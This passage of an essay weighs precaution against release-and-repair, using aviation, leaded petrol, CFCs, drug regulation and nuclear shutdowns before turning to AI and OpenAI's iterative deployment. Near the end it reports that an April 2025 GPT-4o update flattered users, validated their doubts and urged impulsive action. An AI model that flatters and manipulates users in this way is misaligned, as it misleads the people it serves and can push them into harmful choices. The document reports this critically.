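The main practical difficulty is telling protective technologies from dangerous ones. A program that finds security holes helps both a company repairing its software and a criminal trying to break into it. The developer of such a tool can give defenders access some months before everyone else.

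Barnett also objects that the most useful AI systems are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. He expects general-purpose systems that can do most human jobs to improve health far more than specialised medical AI. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also depended on other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. If he is right, a government that speeds up medical AI while holding back general systems will lose much of the benefit that makes delay so harmful.

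His objection is weaker against defences that people already know how to build. A city can improve the ventilation in its schools, and a software company can fix known security holes, without waiting for general-purpose AI. A government could pay for such work now, whatever it decided about the pace of AI, and the work would be useful even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong.

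## Past technologies whose harms were found after release

The case for early release depends on people fixing a technology once they find out what is wrong with it, and history offers some evidence of how well they do this. Airlines have become much safer by learning from crashes, whereas companies kept selling leaded petrol for almost a century after it first killed people. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are an intermediate case, because chemists predicted the damage to the ozone layer before anyone observed it.

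The airliner in the table is the de Havilland Comet, the first passenger jet.

| | Comet airliner | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1952 | 1922 | About 1930 |
| First warning | January 1954, a break-up in flight | 1924, deaths of refinery workers | 1974, a prediction from theory |
| Strong evidence of the cause | 1954, a laboratory test | 1979, a study of children's teeth | 1987, measurements over Antarctica |
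| Correction | Grounded in 1954, redesigned by 1958 | National bans, the last in 2021 | Treaty in 1987, production largely over by 2010 |

### Airliners

Much of what engineers know about aircraft safety comes from crashes. In January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline stopped flying its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes without knowing the cause. Flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and Britain withdrew the Comet's airworthiness certificate.

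Investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split from metal fatigue. De Havilland's earlier tests had suggested it would last much longer. The company redesigned the aircraft, and rival manufacturers used the findings too.

Crashes suit this kind of learning because nobody can overlook one, the wreckage holds evidence of the cause, and the authorities can ground every aircraft of the same type within days. Airlines and manufacturers also usually have a motive to act, since passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. But a quick response still depends on a correct diagnosis. The repair in March 1954 failed because the engineers, though they acted quickly, fixed the wrong things.

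Institutions deserve much of the credit. The 1944 Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose rules on accident investigation, Annex 13, date from 1951. The rules make the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it, and they define the purpose as preventing accidents, not assigning blame. People who are less afraid of punishment have less reason to hide mistakes, and hidden mistakes were one of Short's worries about Wildavsky's theory. After an investigation, national regulators can order repairs to every aircraft of the type involved.

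The rate of fatal airline accidents fell by more than a third, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. In 2025, eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights killed 394 people aboard, up from 244 the year before. Two crashes caused over three-quarters of the 2025 deaths, so a single year is weak evidence of the trend. IATA has an interest in making flying look safe, but fatal airline crashes are hard to hide.

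Aviation's system for sharing lessons from accidents is far from complete. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the accident reports they owed for 2019–2023. In Africa the figure was 19%, and African airlines also had the highest accident rate in 2025, at 7.86 per million flights against 1.32 worldwide. But reports make flying safer only if somebody acts on them. The former Soviet countries in IATA's Commonwealth of Independent States group completed 81% of theirs, the most of any region, and their airlines' accident rate was still twice the world average.

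Regulators sometimes act too late even when they have a good idea of the cause. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing and the American regulator told pilots how to respond but let other 737 MAXs keep flying. Regulators around the world grounded the model only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346.

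Aviation is good evidence that people can learn from errors but poor evidence for permissionless innovation, because manufacturers need a certificate before their aircraft can carry passengers, and pilots and airlines need licences. The falling accident rate reflects these checks as well as what investigators learned from crashes, and IATA's figures can't separate the two. The harm from each error was also limited, because even the worst design flaw could kill only the people aboard a few aircraft, and some on the ground, before somebody noticed it.

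### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors and its partners began selling tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stops engines from knocking and so allows more powerful designs. In 1924 five workers died after suffering convulsions at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey that made the additive, and dozens more went to hospital. The following year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, described what would become known more than fifty years later as the Collingridge dilemma. He warned that the public would be poisoned too, so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before people noticed.

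In 1925, after warnings about leaded gasoline, the US Surgeon General called a conference and the makers suspended sales. A committee of experts then spent about seven months examining some 250 drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The committee also warned that wider use over many years might cause harm that a short study could not detect, and it asked for more research.

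The United States in effect chose to release leaded gasoline and learn about its harms from use, but it left most of the research to the industry. For about four decades, the leading authority on lead and health was Robert Kehoe, a physician whose laboratory depended on money from companies that made or sold the lead additive. He argued that lead occurs naturally in the body, that it does no harm below a certain level, and that critics had to prove otherwise. Ordinary use could not easily prove him wrong, because exhaust causes no visible accident and the loss of a few IQ points is hard to notice in any one child.

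Independent evidence came slowly. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that Americans carried far more lead than people would in a natural environment, so the levels Kehoe called normal already reflected contamination. In 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the children's families.

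The US Environmental Protection Agency had already ordered a gradual reduction in lead in petrol in 1973. The Ethyl Corporation, the main seller of the additive, sued, arguing that the agency had no proof of harm. In 1976 the judges upheld the rule because they read the law as allowing the agency to act on a significant risk. Carmakers also had a reason to want unleaded petrol, since lead ruins the catalytic converters they were starting to fit to meet new pollution limits. The United States finished removing lead from petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

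Poorer countries took much longer to phase out leaded petrol. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used it in 2002, when the agency began its campaign to end its use. Local oil dealers and lead producers resisted, and some refineries needed expensive upgrades. In 2010 Innospec, a British maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe Indonesian officials in order to keep selling it. Algeria was the last country to stop using leaded petrol, in July 2021.

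UNEP estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and saves the world economy $2.45 trillion. It also cites studies suggesting that leaded petrol lowered children's IQ by 5–10 points. UNEP led the campaign against leaded petrol, so it has a reason to favour high estimates, and nobody can count these deaths directly. But even if the estimate of deaths is ten times too high, the yearly number would be about 300 times the number of people who died aboard airliners in 2025.

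Leaded petrol met none of the four conditions under which repair after release can work. The damage was slow and hard to see, doctors could not trace an individual's illness to petrol, no treatment could restore the brain development that lead had impaired in childhood, and the companies best placed to stop profited from the product. Customers had little reason to boycott it, because most of the exhaust went into air that everybody breathed.

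Henderson also foresaw this harm fairly exactly, which counts against the claim that nobody can foresee such harms. A techno-optimist could fairly reply that a government review took place before most of the exposure and gave false reassurance. The review failed because seven months was too short to detect a harm that builds up over years. A longer study might have found it, as might independent monitoring after release, which the committee had more or less asked for.

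### Chlorofluorocarbons

Thomas Midgley, the engineer who discovered the lead additive's effect on knocking, also led the development of CFCs in the late 1920s. He was trying to make refrigerators safer, because many contained poisonous or flammable gases. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, and they were an improvement on every test a regulator of the time would have thought to run. Even long use in refrigerators would not have revealed the problem.

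Chemists discovered the threat CFCs posed to the ozone layer while working on something else. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs throughout the atmosphere with an instrument he had invented. Two chemists in California, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, asked what would happen to the gases. In 1974 they calculated that CFCs would rise to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. According to the chronology in *Ozone and CFC's*, worries about supersonic airliners had already drawn attention to the ozone layer in 1970 and 1971.

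Some governments acted on the theory. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community agreed on voluntary production limits the following year. The Vienna Convention, which 20 nations signed in March 1985, committed them to cooperate on research and protection but set no limits on CFCs. That May, Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Scientists had expected a small, gradual loss because the theory left out reactions that take place on ice clouds in the very cold polar air.

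In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. That same month, research aircraft over Antarctica were gathering the best evidence that CFCs were causing it. Later amendments turned the cut into a full phase-out.

Earlier research made this speed possible. By the time the hole was discovered, scientists already suspected CFCs and had proposed how they could destroy ozone, diplomats had been negotiating for several years, and American firms had replaced CFCs in most spray cans. Without the work of 1974, scientists would have had to start looking for the cause after Farman's discovery. That discovery came from ground measurements that the Survey had begun in the 1950s for general scientific purposes. The hole was found through this general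 research rather than through the use of CFCs, which supports Deutsch's call for research of every kind.

Luck also played a large part. Farman, who discovered the hole, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the problem seemed to be in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Rowland and Molina, later made a similar point about bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. If manufacturers had based their products on bromine, he argued, an ozone hole could have covered the whole world in all seasons in the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to recognise the cause.

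It also helped governments that a fairly small number of companies made CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes. Lead producers had no comparable replacement to sell. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, fought regulation for about a decade but came out in favour of international limits in 1986.

Action on CFCs from 1987 onward avoided an estimated 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to UNEP figures cited in slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013). These estimates compare the real world with one in which CFC use continued, so they depend on assumptions about how much people would have used. The amount of harm that did occur is uncertain, though some people must have developed skin cancer because of the ozone already lost.

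Repair has also been slow. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and in 2022 a scientific panel working for the UN expected Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only around 2066. Spending more money would not speed this up much. Many of the replacement gases turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too. The response to CFCs succeeded through a mixture of anticipation and repair, and because the chemistry happened to leave enough time to act.

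### The Late Lessons reports

The best-known collection of such histories is *Late lessons from early warnings*, from the European Environment Agency, an EU body. Its 2001 volume covered 14 cases, including asbestos, collapsed fisheries and CFCs. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that each case study had to cover when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do. The 2001 volume concluded that some costly consequences could not have been foreseen, but that in many cases officials had ignored early warnings and even "loud and late" ones.

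The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added cases including leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and tobacco smoke. It argues that in its historical health cases there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that businesses were often slow or obstructive. This argument fits leaded petrol well but CFCs less so, because CFCs had been on sale for over forty years before anyone had grounds for concern.

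These volumes are a poor guide to how often warnings are right because of how their cases were selected. For the second volume, the editors and their advisers chose the topics and looked for authors who had already studied a case extensively, many of whom had been involved in it. For example, the European Environment Agency had Needleman co-write the chapter on leaded petrol. He was a leading expert on the subject but also a party to the dispute. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency asked contributors to the first volume to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not by hindsight, which is sensible but hard to do when the outcome is known.

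In almost all the cases in *Late lessons from early warnings*, governments acted too late. For the first volume, the editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found none they thought suitable. In his review, Maynard called this "a very odd statement" and asked how anyone could tell whether a precaution had been unnecessary. If a company abandons a drug because of a worrying laboratory result, for instance, nobody will learn whether it would have hurt patients.

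The second volume tried to fill the gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature for cases that somebody had called over-regulation or a health scare, and found 88. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four qualified. The count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, a 2007 journal article. The full list of cases divides as follows:

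| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Four of the 88 cases were false alarms, but this does not mean that regulators are right 95% of the time. Among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner considered settled, one in eight was a false alarm. If half of the unsettled cases also proved false, the share would be 20 out of 64, or nearly a third. The 88 cases were also drawn from critics' published complaints, most of them from four sources, rather than from a sample of regulations, so the count measures how good the critics' examples were.

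The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that the journal article's criteria could label even a nonexistent risk "real". He objected, for example, to treating a disputed statistical association as a known cause and a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The Scientific Alliance, a lobby group, attacked the "unsettled" verdict on genetically modified crops on Cambridge Network as closer to activism than to a defensible view. It weakened its case by wrongly claiming that the MMR vaccine had received the same verdict. Hansen and Tickner had rejected the link with autism and left the vaccine out only because no government had restricted it.

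Two of the four confirmed false alarms did not involve restricting a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the crop, but the losses were far smaller. In 1976 President Ford ordered a vaccine for every American against a swine flu epidemic that never came. His programme was a precaution against flu, but it was also a very fast release of a new product. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and some died from its side-effects. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but officials thought distribution would then take too long.

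Acting on a warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. The vaccine programme was budgeted at $135 million, and the 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States $7 billion. Leaving aside side-effects, the programme was worth its budget if it had more than about a 2% chance of preventing losses on that scale. By the same reasoning, some of the officials in the Late Lessons cases can be excused for ignoring a weak warning that later proved right.

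Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, arguing that the costs were mainly economic and that people can quickly catch over-regulation. Their own example of saccharin weakens the second point, because the United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener from 1977 until 2000. A launch text on PreventionWeb went further and called precaution "nearly always beneficial" because only four of the 88 cases were false alarms. That doesn't follow, since a restriction can address a real risk and still cost more than it saves.

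Some of the other cases show that regulators often have choices besides a ban. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat against botulism, can form cancer-causing compounds. In 1978 the US government limited the amount of nitrites in bacon rather than banning them, and required producers to add a form of vitamin C, or a similar chemical, that blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the compounds. People had eaten nitrites for centuries before anyone knew of the danger, but once they knew, the fix was quick because it was cheap and a regulator had the power to order it.

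### What case histories cannot show

Suppose scientists warn about 1,000 products and are right about 50. A historian who picks 14 of those 50 can write an accurate book in which every warning was right. An official judging a new warning also needs to know about the other 950, most of which histories leave out. Techno-optimists have the same problem when they cite the internet as an example, or list inventions that a precautionary society would have lost.

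A fairer test starts from a list drawn up before the outcomes were clear. The sociologist Allan Mazur came close to this. He took 31 public controversies between 1948 and 1971 from a book published in 1977 and checked a generation later which alarms had been justified. He judged 18 valid and 13 not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources. The list is small and covers only alarms that became famous, but it suggests that neither believing every prominent warning nor dismissing every one would have been a good policy.

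Mazur also found early signs that usually distinguished valid warnings from false ones. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions than from government agencies or campaign groups. The amount of press coverage made no difference. Resources points out that Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, *Silent Spring*, would have scored badly on these signs because she wrote as a journalist and citizen. The signs may slightly improve the odds of judging a warning correctly, but they can't establish whether a particular warning is valid.

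Even a perfect sample of past technologies would include no error that killed everyone, however likely such errors were. The history of CFCs comes nearest to filling this gap, because chemists can estimate what would have happened if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine. A long list of disasters that people survived is mainly evidence of how well they repair damage of that size.

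## Measured costs of delay and restriction

Histories of technology rarely record what a restriction cost. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing what happened under a restriction with what would probably have happened without it, and several find that the restrictions they studied were expensive. The accuracy of each estimate depends on how well the economist reconstructed that alternative.

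### Drug approval after thalidomide

In 1961 and 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy, most of them in Europe. The law already required proof that a drug was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had used it to keep thalidomide off the American market, though some American doctors had received the drug for experimental use. The scandal helped Congress pass a bill originally aimed at overpriced drugs of doubtful value. The 1962 drug amendments required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. They also removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's decision and gave the agency control over clinical tests.

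In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) examined whether patients had gained from the 1962 drug amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year in 1951–62, but only 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948–62 that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the amendments.

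This finding rests on only fifteen years of data, and introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model accounts for that earlier drop, but Peltzman fitted it to those same years. Companies might also have become more careful after thalidomide even without the law.

A comparison with Britain partly answers this objection. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a 54% fall in the ratio. Peltzman's model implies a fall of 66% for the later period. Since thalidomide had done most of its damage in Europe, it should have frightened British companies at least as much as American ones. The amendments therefore probably caused much, though perhaps not all, of the fall.

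Losing new drugs hurts patients only if the drugs were effective. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing useless drugs, they would have stopped after a few years of experience. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3% of the prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. He concluded that the amendments had saved patients little money on useless drugs, and that patients had lost much more by missing out on effective ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on all prescription drugs.

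The weak step in this argument is the assumption that doctors learn from experience which drugs work. Many patients get better whatever they take, so a doctor who sees one recover can't tell whether the drug was responsible. Stable sales may show only that doctors stick to their habits. Peltzman's own check against expert opinion gives this objection some support. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective, against 2 of 94 from 1964–70. The numbers are small, and he deliberately counted doubtful drugs as ineffective. Even on those pessimistic assumptions, he valued the waste avoided at $100–150 million a year, against $300–400 million in lost benefits.

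McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) soon published a comment on the study in the same journal, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. An essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the policy community's reception of this kind of research as "exceedingly chilly".

Techno-optimists often apply Peltzman's result too broadly. He compared requiring proof of safety and effectiveness with requiring proof of safety alone, so his study is not evidence for selling drugs without any approval. He left drug safety to a companion study, where he reported that the effects on unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs added to the loss.

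### How strict a drug trial should be

Regulators can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. The usual standard gives a drug that doesn't work a 2.5% chance of approval. If regulators lower that chance without enlarging the trial, they will reject more drugs that work.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what risk of approving an ineffective drug would do the least total harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. The usual limit is 2.5%. They calculated 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times that limit, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than current practice.

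An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains the method. Harm runs from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The harm from taking a useless drug is 0.07 for every disease, based on data about the side-effects of medical treatment. The harm from missing a drug that works is the severity of the disease. The calculation also counts harm to people in the trial and the delay that a larger trial imposes on everyone else. Some of the results are:

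| Disease | Americans affected | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5.1 million | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 8.9 million | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
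| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases. The other five, which include diabetes, breast cancer and chronic lung disease, account for about three-quarters of all the cases. For 22 of the diseases, the best trial is larger than a conventional one with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. Under the model, the best policy is therefore a much looser threshold for a few very severe diseases and, for most of the others, more testing than usual.

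The exact percentages depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of the drugs entering a trial work. If only one in ten did, their formula would put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at about 4%, not 28%. They also use a single figure for side-effects, which is crude because many cancer drugs are far more toxic than the average treatment. But the general argument that a dying patient should be able to take bigger risks than one with a mild illness doesn't depend on these numbers.

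The FDA has four programmes that speed up drugs for serious conditions, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no mention in the published descriptions of adjusting the statistical threshold to the severity of the disease. In January 2026 the agency issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The first approach the agency proposes is still to design the trial around the rate of false approvals (*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2026).

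### Closing nuclear power stations

Japan stopped all its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and burned more fossil fuel instead, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, treated the price rise as a natural experiment, because households had done nothing to cause it. They found that people used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. They concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

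In a brief on the study, Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,232 deaths to the evacuation after the accident and project another 130 from radiation. Deaths from higher electricity prices would probably exceed that total within four years, but only if the estimates hold for the whole country, which is an extrapolation. The evacuation was itself a precaution, and it accounts for about 90% of the deaths attributed to the accident.

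The deaths the shutdown caused should be compared with the deaths that future accidents would have caused on average, because the shutdown could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. If another accident as deadly as Fukushima had a 10% chance of happening within four years, the shutdown would have prevented about 136 deaths on average over that period. By this measure the shutdown looks even worse, unless the next accident could have been far more deadly than Fukushima. The government could also have addressed the deaths from cold more cheaply by subsidising heating.

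Germany shut nearly half of its nuclear plants soon after the same accident and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used machine learning and hourly data on power stations to estimate how the electricity system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal-fired plants and imports mostly filled the gap. They put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They concluded that officials would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the policy worthwhile.

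The 2019 working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, put the cost at about $12 billion a year, well above the top of the published range. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) publicised this early version, along with its figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year. The cost estimate also depends on the value given to a life. Deaths made up over 70% of the cost in the working paper, which implies nearly $8 million for each.

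Still, the conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. To offset 1,100 deaths a year, the phase-out would have to prevent accidents that would kill that many people a year on average, such as a 1% yearly chance of an accident that killed 110,000. Fukushima, on the figures above, killed about 1,400, including those who died in the evacuation. If the phase-out caused only 300 pollution deaths a year, an accident with a 1% yearly chance would still have to kill 30,000.

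Both countries withdrew a technology that people had used for decades, so engineers knew how much electricity the reactors produced and roughly how often they failed. An official who delays a new technology knows much less about the benefits and harms that the delay prevents.

### Apps and medical implants

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, made developers ask permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove about a third of available apps out of the store and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law reduces the benefit consumers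 get from apps by about a third in the long run.

The harm from the exits and the fall in new apps depends on how many people would have used the missing apps. If nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, halving the number of new ones will also remove many future successes, which would explain how the estimated loss could be so large.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study probably overestimated the exits because it had no control condition and left out an important variable. Without a group of apps that the law did not affect, it is hard to separate the law's effect from other changes in the store at the time. The estimated loss also doesn't subtract the value of the privacy people gained. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, the law did make European apps less intrusive. The study is reasonable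 evidence that data protection reduced the supply of apps, but it doesn't show that the law did more harm than good.

The study of medical implants is better designed and concerns liability, which More and Thierer prefer to regulation. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sharp increase in the risk of lawsuits against American companies that supplied polymers for implants. They compared the change in implant patenting with the change in patenting of other medical technologies over the same period. Implant patenting fell substantially, by 35% according to Gans, while the suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly.

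The lawsuits hurt the suppliers' customers, the implant makers. A chemical company that earns very little from implants can avoid being sued by refusing to sell to implant makers, leaving them without materials. The main weakness of this evidence is that patents are a poor measure of patients' health.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later paper by the same economists, Galasso and Luo, found that leading makers of medical devices became less likely to launch new products in a category after someone in it had been sued, even if they were not the defendants. It found no such decline in other categories and no fall in patenting. Companies seem to have kept inventing while holding back products in the risky category. This may be what a good liability system should do, or it may be excessive caution, and counting product launches is not enough to tell which.

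### Victims nobody can name

A regulator who wants to keep her job has a reason to delay new drugs. If she approves a drug that kills a hundred people, their families can name them and a legislature may hold hearings. But when a thousand patients die because she delayed a drug that would have saved them, they die of a disease they already had, and even their families don't know that the delay mattered. Suppose early release would save 500 people and kill 100. If she gives the unseen deaths a tenth of the weight of the visible ones, she counts 50 lives saved against 100 lost and delays the drug.

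This is an argument about motives, and direct evidence for it is harder to find. Peltzman found a possible example in hospitals, where committees often decided which drugs to stock. Drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories after one year, compared with 14.0% outside hospitals. Three years later the figures were 11.8% and 13.6%, so hospitals ended up buying much the same drugs as other buyers, but later. He suggested that hospitals feared publicity from a mistake affecting many patients, but thought the committees might simply be slow.

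Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the usual 2.5% threshold would be the best choice for a mild disease, with a severity of 0.02 to 0.04, that affects no more than about 25,000 Americans. Regulators who apply the same threshold to pancreatic cancer are acting as if a missed cure mattered very little. This is consistent with a bias towards delay, but also with habit, since medicine took the threshold from manufacturing.

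The bias can also make officials too lenient. They tend to neglect harm that nobody can trace, and sometimes a product already on sale causes that harm. The children harmed by leaded petrol were as anonymous as patients waiting for a drug, and so are people killed by smoke from a coal plant. Officials are likely to be too strict about products that injure people suddenly and obviously, and too lenient about products that injure them slowly. Companies also push for approval because they lose money while they wait, and patients with a deadly disease can campaign for a drug they know is in trials. The people who lack advocates are mostly those who would benefit from a future product or will suffer from a slow harm in twenty years.

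### How far these findings apply to AI

There seems to be no convincing study yet of how any AI law has changed the amount of AI that companies develop or people use. Such a study would be hard to carry out because developers release new models every few months, so a simple comparison of before and after would have the same fault as the study of apps, but to a greater degree. A better study would compare similar products that a law treats differently, or the same product in countries that received it at different times. It would also need to measure what users gained or lost, since a count of models or start-ups is a poor measure of that.

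Until someone does this, the older studies are the best guide, and they fit some uses of AI much better than others. A system that reads X-rays resembles a drug, because researchers can test it on patients, its mistakes affect one person at a time, and slow approval may lead to deaths in the way Peltzman described. The asymmetry between visible and invisible victims also applies to products such as robotaxis, since fatal crashes make the news and prevented crashes don't. But if a chatbot gradually makes its users worse at reasoning, the people it harms are the less visible victims, and regulators may do too little.

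The implant study suggests a risk in making AI developers liable for everything their customers do. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model may earn very little from hospitals and could refuse to serve them if one lawsuit might cost more than that business is worth. As with the polymer makers, the loss would fall mainly on patients and the firms that build medical products. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by placing more of the liability on the company that adapts the model for medical use, provided that company can test the model properly.

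The comparison is much weaker for the most capable AI systems, because these studies all concern harms with a known upper limit. The German calculation works because people have run reactors for decades and can judge whether an accident that killed 110,000 people had a 1% chance each year. Nobody can make the equivalent judgment about an AI system more capable than any that exists. If such a system had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected deaths would be 8,000 a year, about seven times the working paper's estimate for the German phase-out. At one in a billion, they would be eight a year, and evidence from drugs and reactors cannot establish which figure is closer to the truth.

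## AI products corrected after release

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has argued since at least 2023 that releasing AI systems helps make them safe. Under its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases increasingly capable systems, watches how people use each one, and applies the lessons to that system and the next. OpenAI both runs this process and decides which results count as bad.

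In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that society would cope better if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, arrived gradually rather than suddenly. People would have time to learn what the systems do, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were still fairly low. Releasing weaker systems first would also leave fewer situations in which developers have only one chance to get something right. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that situation too, but they doubt that practice on weaker systems removes it.

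OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) also says that the company tests for foreseeable risks before release, but that no laboratory can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a product. After two years of offering language models to outside developers, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

Two years later, the company wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. It had therefore treated early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to need, and at first withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a continuous series of systems, and argued that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because the best way to prepare for the next system is to learn from the current one.

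Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought OpenAI's statement subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would be close to the stricter of Thierer's two standards, under which only actual harm justifies a restriction. The statement is more cautious than this in places. The company says it may limit some future systems to trusted users or controlled settings, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

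The argument is also narrower than accelerationists need. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* pointed out that it doesn't support AI research at full speed, because a company could release every model gradually and still wait longer before training the next one, which would give society more time to adjust.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

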